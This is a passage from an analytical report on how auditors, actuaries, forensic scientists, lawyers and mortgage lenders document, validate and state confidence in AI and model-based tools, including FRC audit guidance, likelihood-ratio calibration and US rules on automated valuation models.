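| Why the firm trusts it | Governance, and the main steps in certification, including tests | Evidence that the central team approved the tool for this audit |
| How staff understand it | Training and guidance, including ways to counter automation bias, and how the design makes the tool explainable | Normally nothing |
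| What the team did with the output | Nothing | How the output led to a conclusion or to further work |

The firm should also record centrally how its use of the tool fits the UK government's five principles for AI, which concern safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to contest a decision.

The more widely a firm uses a tool, the more the FRC expects to find in the firm's central records, and the more unusual the tool or its use, the more it expects on the audit file. For a journal-testing program that runs on every audit, the file can be short. If the firm's software blocks every version except the latest approved one, the file need not give the version number, since a reader can work it out from the date and the central history. But if one team writes a prompt for an LLM to extract rent reviews from a single client's thousand leases, nobody has tested it centrally,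 so most of the case for trusting it has to be on that client's file.

What auditors must keep on file depends largely on whether the software counts as an "automated tool and technique", the standards' term for technology that performs audit procedures. The FRC puts programs that draft working papers, check them for omissions or answer staff questions about the firm's methods in a separate group. Auditors may not need to record the use of these programs on the audit file, unless an experienced auditor would need to know about it to understand the basis for the report or a significant matter. The boundary is uncertain. *Technology Catalog of Issues Proposed Actions* (2025), from the IAASB, the board that writes the international standards, raises the question of whether the term covers the platform on which auditors compile their files, or Excel when it does routine sums.

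The lighter treatment of drafting tools seems too lenient in one respect. If an LLM drafts the paragraph explaining why a suspicious payment is innocent, and a tired manager accepts it, the file will contain fluent reasons that no auditor worked out. An outsider could understand the paragraph without realising this.

### The wrongly described journals

The FRC illustrates these duties with an invented case. XYZ LLP audits ABC PLC, a listed retailer, and has built a tool to look for fraud in ABC's journals, the entries that record amounts in a company's accounts. Auditors have usually filtered journals by fixed rules, such as an odd posting time or a particular value. The new tool looks for entries that are unusual compared with the rest of the ledger, so it can detect subtler patterns.

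The firm considers two kinds of model. One applies statistical techniques to each ledger and needs no training. The other is a neural network that learns from the company's current and past data what its transactions normally look like. The firm would train a new network for each company, so that nothing carries over from other clients, and would freeze it before live use so that it stops learning. With either model, the firm requires the tool to show which features of an entry made it look unusual, so that the audit team can choose suitable follow-up work.

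A model that looks for unusual entries can miss an error that a company makes routinely, such as always posting a certain payment to the wrong account. The firm therefore also runs fixed rules, including one that flags combinations of accounts its technical staff consider odd. An entry either passes or fails a rule, while the model scores how unusual it is, so the firm has to decide how much weight to give the rules and the model's score.

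The FRC gives no numbers, but a simple version might add 30 points for a failed rule and up to 60 for how unusual the model rates the entry, and treat a total of 50 or more as high risk. An entry that fails one rule and gets 5 points from the model scores 35, so nobody has to follow it up. If the model gives the same entry 25 points, the total is 55 and somebody does. Raising the threshold to 60 would mean nobody had to. In the FRC's example, the firm sets the weights through theory and experiments with data. The finished tool usually flags about as many entries as the old method, or fewer, though the FRC says this was not an aim. A firm that chose its threshold to suit its staff's workload would have trouble defending it.

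Before running the tool, the team checks that the ledger is complete and accurate and has the necessary fields, such as who posted each entry and when. It also considers whether its other work has already reduced the risk of fraud enough. It records that the criteria for using the tool are met and that the tool uses AI.

Some of the flagged journals have values that are uncommon for their description and time of posting. Suppose the ledger contains 60 late-Friday entries described as "staff travel", 55 for about 9,000 and five for about 150. The tool flags the five small entries. The team checks the receipts and finds that all five are train fares recorded correctly.

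XYZ's methodology also requires the team to understand why it was reasonable for the tool to flag these items as unusual, and to watch for signs that its criteria for risk are wrong for this client. If 150 is a normal amount for staff travel, then 9,000 is the unusual one, and the tool failed to flag 55 unusual entries. The team examines those too and finds that the transactions are genuine but the descriptions are wrong. In this version of the example, somebody might have entered shop rents as travel.

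The team must then record why it concluded that none of the journals, including the extra ones, was fraudulent, and why it believes the wrong descriptions are confined to those it found. The second explanation is harder, because rereading the 55 entries would not help. The team would need evidence from outside those entries, perhaps showing that one clerk used one faulty template.

Because the model judges each entry against the others, correct entries can stand out when enough of the others are wrong. With only a list of flags, the team would have looked at five train tickets. Only the reason for the flags pointed towards the other 55. The FRC wrote this example to illustrate a way of working. In it, the tool gives a true reason and the team has time to think about it, but the example offers no evidence of how often either happens.

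### What counts as an explanation?

The FRC defines explainability as how far people can understand a tool's behaviour or decisions, which doesn't require understanding its inner mechanics. An explanation may be approximate, and another program may produce it afterwards by examining how changes in the input affect the output.

The FRC mentions two methods that work this way. Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) varies the details of a single case and fits a simple formula to how the model's answer changes. Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) divides the credit for a result among the features that led to it. For each feature, it averages how much the result changes when that feature is added, over every order in which the features could be added.

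For example, the model might give an average entry a strangeness score of 10 and one of the train fares a score of 80. SHAP has to divide the extra 70 points between the fare's description and its value. The description alone might add 10 points and the value alone none, because the ledger is full of entries for 150. If the description is added first, it gets 10 points and the value gets the remaining 60. If the value is added first, it gets none and the description gets all 70. SHAP averages the two results, which gives the description 40 points and the value 30.

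These figures add up correctly, but an auditor who sees "description 40, value 30" may not realise that the value is strange only in combination with that description, as it was in the travel example. Staff may therefore need training in reading explanations as well as in using the tool. The FRC's central records include guidance on interpreting outputs.

There is a good case for the FRC's definition, because an auditor deciding what to do about a journal for 150 gains nothing from a printout of the network's internal numbers, but may gain a lot from knowing that the value looked odd for staff travel. But an approximate explanation can misstate what drove the model, and the team might accept a plausible but wrong reason and stop investigating. Experiments can test whether explanations help people catch errors in practice. The FRC lets the required level of explainability depend on the tool's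 purpose, so a firm might reasonably accept less from a tool that suggests extra items to examine than from one whose output is itself evidence.

### When the supplier will not say

Many firms buy their tools, and the FRC accepts that they may be unable to get a model's development history from the supplier. It still expects the firm to document how its use of the tool meets auditing and ethical standards, how the firm made sure that any use of data for training or testing was lawful, which versions the supplier supports, and whether, how and when the supplier will update the tool. The firm may rely on independent assurance, an outside examiner's report on the supplier's product or claims, to show that the tool works as intended. It must make its own judgement about explainability from whatever information it can get.

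Some suppliers update their tools continuously without version numbers. The firm must then document how it ensures that the tool remains suitable. For example, it could run the tool every month on the same test ledger, containing planted errors, and record which errors the tool finds.

If a supplier leaves a question unanswered, RICS tells the surveying firm to enter it in its risk register. Independent assurance is a better fallback, because an examiner may see material that the supplier would not show customers. But an examiner's finding in March that a tool worked on test data does not show that it will work in December for a retailer with badly labelled journals. The FRC does not specify what a firm should do if the supplier provides neither the information nor an independent opinion. The firm would still have to document why it is confident in the tool, so it would need good results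 from its own tests. Without them, it should probably not rely on the tool for audit evidence.

### How much is too much?

The FRC warns that over-documentation can divert time and resources from work that would do more for audit quality. In its example, a team uses an LLM to research a company's circumstances during risk assessment and checks every output against the cited source. The FRC thinks the team may then appropriately record less about the tool. If the LLM reports a lawsuit against the company's main supplier and the auditor reads the court filing, the filing is the evidence, and it hardly matters how the auditor found it.

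As with the surveyor's condition report, though, checking what the LLM found does not reveal what it missed, such as a second lawsuit. A few lines on which searches the team ran and what else it consulted would help a reviewer judge how likely an omission was.

Teams also have to decide what to keep when they have run a tool several times. The FRC lets them judge whether to document the key aspects of every run or only the last. ISA 230 lets auditors discard superseded drafts and notes of preliminary thinking, but they still have to account for conflicting information on a significant matter. Suppose a first run flags 80 journals, including a large one that the finance director posted at midnight. The team changes a setting, and the second run flags 35 journals, but not that one. If fraud is a significant matter in this audit, the file ought to address the midnight journal as conflicting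 information, even though the first run might look like a superseded draft.

### The American file

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation that Congress established, oversees the audits of public companies. Its documentation standard, *AS 1215*, contains almost the same experienced-auditor test.

The American rule on conflicting information is a little stricter. British auditors must document how they dealt with the information, while American auditors must also keep the information itself if it relates to a significant finding or issue. In that case, they would have to keep the midnight journal on file along with their reasons for dismissing it. American auditors must keep the whole file for seven years.

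AS 1215 lets firms keep some records centrally, such as those on staff training and the firm's independence, provided that the audit file refers to them. It does not mention software testing. A firm could reasonably keep its certification records centrally too, but there is no American equivalent of the FRC's two lists to show how much the individual file can leave out.

American auditors also have far less time to complete the file. The PCAOB cut the maximum period for assembling it from 45 days to 14 (Federal Register, 2024). The new limit applied first to firms that audit more than 100 public companies, for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2024, and a year later to all other firms. An American auditor who releases a report on 1 March must complete the file by 15 March, whereas a British auditor who dates a report 1 March has until 30 April.

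Bramwell, in *New PCAOB Rules Would Push Auditors to Assemble Final Documentation More Quickly*, gives two reasons for the shorter deadline. Electronic working papers take less time to put together than paper ones, and a shorter period leaves less opportunity to alter the file improperly. The deadline should also help with AI tools, although neither reason concerns them, because a team with only two weeks has to save prompts, settings and outputs as it works, while they still exist.

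Audits of private companies follow standards from the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), which also include the experienced-auditor test. In CalCPA's *AI Standard Setting Regulation in Audit Part 1*, a survey of the American rules, accountant Svetlana Gadzhieva warns that a note reading "AI tool was used" does not meet this test. The file has to show the nature of the procedure, the basis for the conclusion and the significant judgements the auditor made about the output.

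### Rules for data analysis that leave out AI

The PCAOB's most relevant recent rules concern "technology-assisted analysis", the use of software to examine electronic information. In June 2024 the board amended AS 1105, its standard on audit evidence, and AS 2301, its standard on how auditors respond to risks. The amendments apply to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, so auditors are first applying them to most companies' 2026 accounts.

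The SEC's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board; Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules* (2024) explains changes that require auditors who use one procedure for several purposes to achieve each of them. For example, if auditors use a program both to find risky customers and to prove that sales took place, a list of risky customers is not enough to prove the sales. Auditors must also evaluate the reliability of electronic information that a company received from outside and passed on to them, such as a file of bank transactions, which someone at the company could have edited. The PCAOB (2025) published staff examples to help auditors apply this rule.

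Another change applies when software picks out items in a test of details, which is a check on individual transactions or balances. The auditor must investigate those items. The CalCPA article's summary says the auditor must also determine whether they indicate misstatements or weak controls, individually or together. In the travel example, this kind of duty would require an auditor to investigate the five train fares. It would less clearly require investigating the 55 entries the tool passed, though the general duty to obtain enough appropriate evidence might.

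The board deliberately limited the scope of the amendments, which, according to the SEC notice, do not cover matters specific to AI or how a firm decides under its quality control system that a tool is suitable. American auditors therefore have detailed rules on following up a tool's results but very little on documenting their reasons for trusting the tool.

### Does AI need its own guidance?

The CalCPA article describes firms as assuming that the older standards permit AI if the firms validate it properly. The PCAOB has not confirmed this. There is also no safe harbour, meaning a set of steps that would protect a firm from criticism if it followed them.

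Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, argued for guidance in remarks to the board's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025). She warned that firms unsure how to defend an AI procedure under the rules may return to less effective manual methods because inspectors know them. She wanted clear principles on model validation, documentation and quality control, as well as training to help inspectors judge AI procedures fairly. Her argument is plausible, since a bad inspection hurts the firm while much of the benefit of a better audit goes to investors, but she gave no example of a firm that had gone back to manual methods.

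The Daily Upside's *Christina Ho Has Questions About Your Audit Bill* reports that Ho has since moved to Oath CPAs, an audit firm that uses AI to test every transaction instead of a sample. She now has a commercial interest in the wider use of AI. She describes the firm's approach as "machine checking machine", with a human who remains accountable, and says her biggest concerns about it are false output and automation bias.

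According to the CalCPA article, PCAOB inspectors have criticised firms in recent reports for using AI to find unusual journal entries without documenting how they calibrated the algorithm, what data it used or how they evaluated false alarms. These gaps count as deficiencies even if the tool's output was right. The general standards were evidently enough for inspectors to find fault, but the FRC's guide and invented case cover calibration, data and the follow-up of false alarms, and a firm that had followed them might have avoided the criticism.

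Requiring too much documentation is also a danger. The same article reports a board member's fear that inspectors might demand so much documentation of AI models that an AI procedure would cost more to defend than manual sampling. A long official checklist could have that effect, but guidance that also told firms what they may leave out, as the FRC's does, would reduce that risk.

The international board, the IAASB, has chosen to issue guidance without new rules. It held discussions with 243 auditors, regulators and others, and its *Technology Quality Management Roundtables Feedback* (2026) concludes that ISQM 1 and ISA 220, the companion standard for individual audits, provide a strong foundation but that people need more practical clarity. In November 2026 the board published the first of four guides on applying these standards to AI tools. According to its *Technology and the Future of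 Audit and Assurance*, the guide explains what such a tool is and how the firm and the audit team divide responsibility, and it adds no requirements.

The board is also revising its standards on audit evidence, responses to risk and analytical procedures. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *Public Policy and Technical Alert* (2026), the proposals would redefine audit evidence for a digital environment and strengthen the duty to evaluate whether information is relevant and reliable. Comments are due by 15 December 2026. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) notes that the board has kept to general principles here and has not set rules for particular technologies.

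The PCAOB is moving in a similar direction, more slowly. Its agenda page, *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists planned staff guidance on the use of "super intelligence" by companies and their auditors. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" and gave it the same scope as the existing legal definition of AI, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The board gives no date for the guidance, and its broader work on data and technology is still a research project.

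A more immediate change is QC 1000, the American counterpart to ISQM 1. It takes effect on 15 December 2026, a year later than planned, with amendments that the SEC approved in November. As first adopted, the standard requires firms to identify their own risks to audit quality. Bramwell (2025), in *PCAOB Postpones Effective Date of New Quality Control Standard by One Year*, gives technology-based audit tools as an example. QC 1000 should therefore bring the testing and approval of AI tools into a firm's formal system, even though the 2024 amendments on data analysis did not address the subject.

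None of this guidance is likely to give auditors the certainty some of them want. British firms have had the FRC's lists since June 2025, but an inspector can still decide that a particular file fails ISA 230. The international guide most relevant to the audit file, on using AI tools in individual audits, is due in April or May 2027, after many auditors will have signed their reports on companies' 2026 accounts.

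## Which professions require practitioners to say how sure they are?

Surveyors must give reasons in their reliability decisions, and auditors must give them in their working papers, but neither has to give a probability. A reader can learn why a surveyor relied on an LLM's condition report without learning whether the surveyor thought it 70% or 99% likely to be right. Forensic scientists in England and Wales should put a number on the strength of their evidence when they have the data to do so. British rules require actuaries to communicate uncertainty, but not to express it as a probability. American lawyers must verify what they submit, but no ethics rule requires them to state how confident they are.

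### Actuaries test models and describe uncertainty

Actuaries estimate the cost of future events such as insurance claims and pensions, and they began using opaque tools early. In the late 1990s, American actuaries were using hurricane and earthquake models that other specialists had built to help set insurance premiums. The Actuarial Standards Board, which is separate from the appraisers' board, approved a standard on such models in 2000. Its *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56* has applied since October 2020 to models of all types where the user's reliance on the output has a material effect.

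Actuaries who report a model's results should understand its basic operation, its known weaknesses and the inputs that affect it most. If a vendor built the model and they can learn little about its workings, they should disclose how much they relied on it. They should also make a reasonable attempt to learn what the vendor designed it to do, how it generally works, and what its main strengths and limitations are.

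Unlike RICS, the Actuarial Standards Board expects practitioners to validate the model's output. One suggested method is to give the model the conditions of a past period and compare its results with what happened. Another is to test the model on hold-out data, which the developer kept back when building it. Suppose an insurer builds a model of motor claims from four-fifths of its policies, and the model predicts claims of 9 million on the remaining fifth. If those policies actually cost 12 million, the actuary has found a serious fault without needing to examine how the model works.

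The actuary's report should disclose the model's purpose, its material limitations, any material inconsistencies among its assumptions, and any reliance on other people's models or expertise. The list doesn't include a range or probability, so an actuary could validate a model thoroughly and still report a single figure with a paragraph about its limitations.

British actuaries have a more explicit duty to communicate uncertainty. Under the FRC's *TAS 100* (2023), they must communicate any uncertainty inherent in actuarial information, so that users can rely on it. They should explain each material uncertainty, define terms such as "best estimate", and show how sensitive the results are to their material judgements. They may depart from these detailed expectations if they can justify it.

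However, a sensitivity shows how much a result would change if an assumption changed, not how likely that change is. Suppose an actuary tells a pension scheme's trustees that its promises will cost 500 million, or 520 million if members live a year longer than assumed. If members do live longer, nobody can show that the actuary was overconfident, because the actuary never stated a level of confidence. An 80% range of 470 to 540 million could be checked against the actual cost, although that might not be known for decades.

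The FRC also tells actuaries to consider whether a model consistently overestimates or underestimates. This covers only part of calibration, since a model can be right on average while its ranges are far too narrow.

The British position on opaque models is stricter than the American one. The FRC's *Technical Actuarial Guidance* (2024) lets actuaries understand a model indirectly, by analysing how its output responds to its inputs. But an actuary who still cannot understand the model may be unable to comply with TAS 100. An American actuary in that position may continue after disclosing their reliance on the model.

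This strictness can lead to less accurate models. In one of the FRC's examples, an actuary compares five models for pricing motor insurance. The insurer's existing model is the easiest to understand and the least accurate. The actuary recommends the fourth most accurate, because the insurer's decision-makers can understand it about as well as the old one, with less need for approximate explanations from techniques such as LIME and Shapley values. The choice may be sensible, but the example ranks the models without showing how much their accuracy differs. If the most accurate model were 1% better, giving it up would make little difference, but if it were 20% better, the insurer might charge many drivers the wrong premium.

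In another example, an actuary uses a neural network to estimate death rates, retrains it on different data with similar trends, and checks that the results are broadly similar. TAS 100 does not require the actuary to be able to recreate an identical model. This stability is useful evidence, but a model can give similar results each time and still be wrong.

### Forensic scientists validate methods before use

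The Forensic Science Regulator sets quality standards for criminal cases in England and Wales and has statutory powers to investigate and intervene. Its Parliament-approved code of practice, *Forensic science activities* (2025), requires laboratories to show that a method is fit for its purpose before they use it.

The laboratory must set its acceptance criteria before the experiments start. If the method does not meet them, staff must either abandon it or amend it and reconsider the validation. The Forensic Science Regulator warns that repeating the tests on the same samples risks tailoring the method to those samples. Somebody who neither developed the method nor ran the validation must evaluate the results. Even a small software change may need a fresh assessment.

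These rules also cover methods that rely on a person's visual judgement, such as handwriting comparison. Their validation should include cases where the correct answer (the "ground truth") is known. The laboratory must keep the validation report for 30 years after it last uses the method.

The international standard, part 4 of ISO 21043 (*Forensic sciences*, 2025), is looser on validation. It covers opinions based on human judgement as well as those from statistical models. It requires suitable methods of interpretation but only recommends validation studies to support them. Its clause on likelihood ratios is mandatory, though. *The Trojan Horse of ‘Impossibility’* (Kotsoglou and Biedermann, 2026) quotes it as requiring that an examiner "shall assess" how probable the observations would be under each competing account.

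### What a likelihood ratio means

Suppose a burglar leaves a shoeprint whose pattern, size and wear agree with a suspect's trainer. If that trainer made the print, the examiner would expect to see this agreement 90% of the time. If another shoe made it, survey data suggest that the agreement would occur only 0.3% of the time. The likelihood ratio (LR) divides the first probability by the second:

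LR = 0.9 / 0.003 = 300

The agreement between the print and the suspect's trainer is 300 times more probable if the trainer made the print than if it did not. As *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* explains, the odds after hearing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. The odds that the trainer made the print are therefore 300 to 1 only if they were even beforehand.

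If the other evidence puts the odds at 1 to 3,000, multiplying by 300 gives 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the other evidence is stronger and puts the odds at 1 to 10, they become 30 to 1, or about 97%. The examiner reports the same ratio in both cases and leaves the odds to the jury. Confusing the ratio with the odds of the account being true is known as the prosecutor's fallacy, and the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), guidance on interpretation, supplies wording for reports to guard against it.

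How precisely the examiner should state the ratio depends on the data behind it. With plenty of relevant, good data, the examiner can give a specific figure, such as 300. With limited data that another expert can inspect, the examiner should give only an order of magnitude, such as between 100 and 1,000 times more probable, and a verbal equivalent. An examiner who has only experience to go on should use words alone and warn that other experts may well disagree. Nobody should convert those words into a number. The guidance is not binding in itself, but a laboratory that takes another approach must be able to show how it meets the code.

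### Testing whether the ratios are calibrated

Likelihood ratios can be tested for calibration, as a valuer's price ranges can. A ratio of 100 should occur 100 times as often among pairs from the same source as among pairs from different sources.

To check whether a comparison program's likelihood ratios are calibrated, a laboratory can make 10,000 pairs of prints from the same shoe and 10,000 from different shoes. Suppose the program gives a ratio of about 100 for 2,000 of the same-shoe pairs. If it is calibrated, it should give that ratio for about 20 of the different-shoe pairs. If it gives that ratio for 200 of them, the results support a ratio of only 10, and the program overstates the evidence tenfold. A ratio of one million is much harder to check, because even a calibrated program would almost never give it for any of 10,000 different-shoe pairs.

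Researchers also summarise performance in a single score. One such measure, which appears in the literature behind *A Decision-Theoretic Framework for Comparing Likelihood Ratio Methods* (2026), is the log likelihood ratio cost:

Cost = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over same-source pairs + average of log₂(1 + LR) over different-source pairs]

A perfect method scores 0, and one that always gives a ratio of 1, meaning that the evidence favours neither account, scores 1. Confident mistakes raise the score sharply. Before averaging, a ratio of 100 adds only about 0.014 for a same-source pair but about 6.7 for a different-source pair. The score also rises when a method is well calibrated but poor at telling sources apart. Researchers can measure poor calibration separately by rescaling the method's ratios to fit the known answers as well as possible and seeing how far the score falls.

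Verbal opinions can be tested in a similar way. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* (Aggadi, Moreton and Busey, 2026) reanalyses several tests of face comparison. In one, 57 examiners judged 20 pairs of photographs, 12 of which showed the same person. The researchers used the spread of answers to estimate a likelihood ratio for each pair. The highest ratio was only about 27, but 30 examiners chose "strong support" for the same person when judging that pair. Some forensic scales reserve "strong support" for ratios between 1,000 and 10,000.

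Aggadi and colleagues conclude that examiners' language overstates the evidence by several orders of magnitude. The size of the gap is uncertain because the scale in this test did not define "strong support" as a number. The organisers also chose the photographs partly for their difficulty, so clearer images might justify higher ratios. But a juror who hears "strong support" cannot tell which meaning the examiner intends.

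The Forensic Science Regulator expects experts to calibrate their expertise regularly, but uses the word more loosely, describing calibration partly as agreement with other experts. Experts can agree and still be badly calibrated, for example if ten examiners all report a ratio of 1,000 when the evidence supports 30. The Regulator prefers proficiency tests with known answers, ideally ones the expert does not recognise as tests, and ranks peer review last among the alternatives. It also tells experts to state in their reports when they have no structured data and their knowledge has not been meaningfully calibrated. Neither actuarial standard contains an equivalent warning.

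Examiners can still avoid giving a likelihood ratio by claiming certainty. ISO 21043 permits a categorical opinion if the examiner judges that the observations would be impossible under any alternative. Kotsoglou and Biedermann give the example of a firearms examiner who attributes a bullet to one gun and so excludes every other gun in the world. This sets the ratio's denominator to zero, giving the evidence an infinite strength that no test of finite size could establish.

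Their objection is persuasive for attributing a bullet to a gun, but less so for ruling out a source. For example, a small shoe cannot leave the complete outline of a much larger one. The Regulator's guidance uses categorical opinions mainly for exclusions and for classifying materials, and even in those cases it asks for the remaining uncertainty to be stated.

### Lawyers verify but state no confidence

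The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, explains how its model ethics rules apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, since the states set the binding rules. Under it, lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what the tool they use can and cannot do, and how much they must check its output depends on the tool and the task. Before filing a document in court, they must review its citations and analysis and correct any errors.

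The opinion accepts testing as a partial substitute for reading everything. A lawyer who wants an LLM to summarise a large set of contracts may first test it on a smaller number, checking its summaries against the contracts by hand. If the summaries prove accurate, the lawyer may not have to read the whole set. The opinion does not specify how many contracts to test or how many errors to tolerate, and the lawyer need not tell the client the error rate.

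Courts have since enforced the duty to verify. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 over an opening brief in which 21 of 23 case quotations were fabricated. The court said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. Stating a probability would not have helped the court, because a lawyer who is 95% sure that a case exists can look it up.

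Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 covers machine output that a party offers as evidence without an expert witness. The output would have to meet Rule 702's reliability test for expert testimony, which includes sufficient data and reliable methods. Simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The federal judiciary's rules committee published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until 16 February 2026. On that timetable, the rule could not take effect before December 2027, and it would also need approval from the Judicial Conference and the Supreme Court. Judges applying Rule 702 may consider a method's known error rate, so the proposal could lead more parties to measure error rates, but it would not require the machine to attach a probability to each output.

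### Why do the professions differ?

Calibration is easiest to test when outcomes arrive soon and similar cases repeat. Motor insurance meets both conditions, because thousands of similar policies produce most of their claims within a few years. Calibration is hard to test for pensions, since the last payment may be sixty years away.

Forensic scientists seldom find out whether their conclusion in a real case was right. A conviction does not prove that the suspect's shoe made the print, because the jury may have relied partly on the examiner's evidence. But laboratories can make as many test prints from known shoes as they can afford, so examiners can be tested repeatedly on similar cases.

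Lawyers can check within minutes whether a cited case exists, so they don't need to estimate the likelihood. It may take years to learn whether an argument will succeed, and the next case will have different facts and perhaps a different judge. A lawyer who gives many clients a percentage chance of winning could compare those estimates with the outcomes, but the record would grow slowly and have gaps where clients settled.

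The rules probably also depend on how the judgement is used. If they depended only on how easily it can be tested, actuaries in motor insurance would have the strictest duty to state probabilities, ahead of forensic scientists. A jury has to combine a shoeprint with an alibi and a witness's testimony, so it needs to know how strong the shoeprint evidence is. An insurer can ask its actuary to run the model again with different assumptions.

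### The case against numbers

The Forensic Science Regulator worries that jurors will read more precision into a figure than the expert intended, so under the guidance experts should give orders of magnitude when data are limited. This addresses false precision, but it works less well if the expert has chosen the wrong data.

In the shoeprint example, the 0.3% might come from national sales. If the trainer is fashionable in the suspect's neighbourhood, the right figure could be 3%, and the ratio would fall from 300 to 30. *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues more broadly that a likelihood ratio depends on personal choices, and that the mathematics of updating one's own beliefs does not justify adopting another person's ratio. Experts who report a ratio should therefore show how much it changes under other reasonable models. In the shoeprint case, the expert could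 report both 30 and 300 and explain the choice of population.

Supporters of likelihood ratios also reply that a juror need not share the examiner's personal beliefs to use a ratio from a method that has performed well on thousands of known pairs. *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (Morrison, Elliot and colleagues, 2025) favours methods that laboratories have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. This reply depends on how closely the test resembles the case, because good results on clean prints are little evidence of how well a method works on a smeared one.

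An examiner who says "probable identification" instead of giving a number has still made a personal judgement about how common the trainer is, but the defence can no longer see the 0.3% and challenge it. *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* criticises scales with such terms because nobody has calibrated them.

Practitioners may also fear liability. If an actuary gives a 90% range and the cost falls outside it, a claimant's lawyer can present the range to a court as a mistake. But 90% ranges should miss one time in ten. An actuary who can show that 181 of 200 earlier ranges contained the result has better evidence of competence than one who can only point to a paragraph of caveats. Newcomers can't use this defence, nor can anyone whose results will take decades to arrive, and a court looking at a single large loss may not give it much weight.

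The same fear could push practitioners towards ranges too wide to be useful. A standards body could discourage this by saying that a miss is not in itself evidence of negligence, and by having reviewers check the width of the ranges as well as the number of hits. Where no test is possible, requiring a percentage would mostly lead practitioners to invent one. The forensic approach is better there, because the expert gives the basis for the opinion and says that nobody has calibrated it.

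## How is a tool that returns a single figure checked?

An automated valuation model (AVM) is much easier to test than a lawyer's forecast of a trial. It gives one number for each house, many of those houses later sell at a recorded price, and the sales are similar enough to analyse together. A tester can compare thousands of estimates with sale prices without knowing how the model works.

### From past sales to an estimate

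Developers build most AVMs from records of past sales, which typically give each home's price, date, location, size and type. They fit a formula or a set of rules that reproduces those prices as closely as possible. A simple model might start at 80,000 and add 2,000 for each square metre, because other numbers gave larger errors on the past sales. The model also has to bring old prices up to date. If a similar house next door sold for 280,000 two years ago and local prices have since risen by 6%, that sale is evidence for a value of about 297,000.

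Tesseract Academy's *Testing land valuation methods* (2026), a report for the Welsh Government, compares several designs. One combines five formulas, each for a single type of property, with a sixth for all types, and another model sets the weight of each formula. A second design uses gradient boosting, which builds decision trees one after another, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. A third is a group of LLMs working together. Gradient boosting predicted best overall, but Tesseract Academy still considers it too inaccurate for official valuations. Because all the designs produce a number, the same test can rank them, including the group of LLMs.

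### The American rule on AVMs

Since 1 October 2025, US lenders have had a specific legal duty to control the quality of the AVMs behind many of their mortgages. The FDIC and five other federal agencies explain the rule in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders must have policies, procedures and controls that hold their AVMs to quality control standards with five aims:

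- users can have a high level of confidence in the estimates
- the data are safe from manipulation
- lenders try to avoid conflicts of interest
- lenders test and review the AVMs on random samples
- the AVMs comply with the laws against discrimination

Congress wrote the first four into the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the agencies added the fifth.

Manipulation and conflicts of interest can distort a valuation even if the model is good. A loan officer who enters a bedroom that does not exist may get an inflated value. A lender can also inflate values by choosing among models. Suppose it runs three AVMs, each correct on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 8%. If the lender always uses the highest figure, it will overvalue houses by nearly 7% on average, or about 20,000 on a house worth 300,000.

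The rule binds mortgage originators, broadly the businesses that take mortgage applications or offer mortgage terms for gain, and secondary market issuers, which turn mortgages into securities for investors. It applies when they use an AVM to decide whether to grant, change or end a mortgage on someone's main home, or to make some decisions about securities. It also covers business loans secured by the borrower's main home, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025). The rule does not cover AVMs that lenders use only to monitor existing loans or to review a finished appraisal.

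Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that dominate the secondary market, may let a lender skip the appraisal if the lender's estimate or the contract price is acceptable according to their own models. The two companies, not the lender, are then responsible for the quality of the AVM. Many commenters had told the agencies that lenders could hardly check these models because the two companies do not share their data and testing.

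The rule also does not cover appraisers' use of AVMs in appraisals. The agencies reason that an appraiser's conclusion must have independent support and not rely on an AVM. They add that a lender may be unable to oversee the software of every appraiser it works with. The first reason does not fit well with the March draft of Advisory Opinion 41, which lets appraisers rely on a tool's output once they have evaluated it. A few commenters wanted the rule to cover appraisers too, because AVMs without quality control might mislead lenders and consumers.

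The rule does cover AVMs used for an "evaluation", a simpler estimate that banks may obtain for some loans instead of an appraisal. People who prepare evaluations do not need an appraiser's credential or have to follow USPAP, and they rely on AVMs more heavily than appraisers do. The same figure of 300,000 may therefore be covered by the rule in an evaluation but not in an appraisal.

The agencies set no numerical thresholds. A lender has to decide how large its random sample should be, how often to test, and how much error is too much. The RICS standard also leaves these choices open, but an American lender would struggle to show a high level of confidence in its AVM's estimates without measuring their errors.

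### Objections to the rule

The agencies received about 50 comments on their proposal, and most supported its flexibility. A minority wanted firmer instructions. One argued that community banks might prefer clear and simple rules, and another that borrowers deserve the same protection from a small lender as from a large one. Others proposed standard confidence scores and reporting formats. According to the Federal Register notice, the agencies thought that lenders differ too much and models change too quickly for a prescriptive rule. This is a good argument against setting a single maximum error, but a weaker one against standardizing how errors are reported. A reporting standard would let lenders compare models and would not ban any of them.

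Commenters also said that small lenders cannot test a vendor's model, because they see neither its data nor its method and make too few loans for meaningful statistics. A simple calculation supports the point about sample size. Suppose a vendor claims that 80% of its estimates fall within 10% of the sale price, and a small bank has 40 sales to check. If the claim is true, the bank should find about 32 estimates within that range, with a standard deviation of 2.5. If the true share were only 70%, it would expect 28, but a model as good as the vendor claimed could easily produce 28 by chance. With 4,000 sales, the expected counts would be 3,200 and 2,800, with a standard deviation of only about 25 for the first, so the bank could easily tell the two apart.

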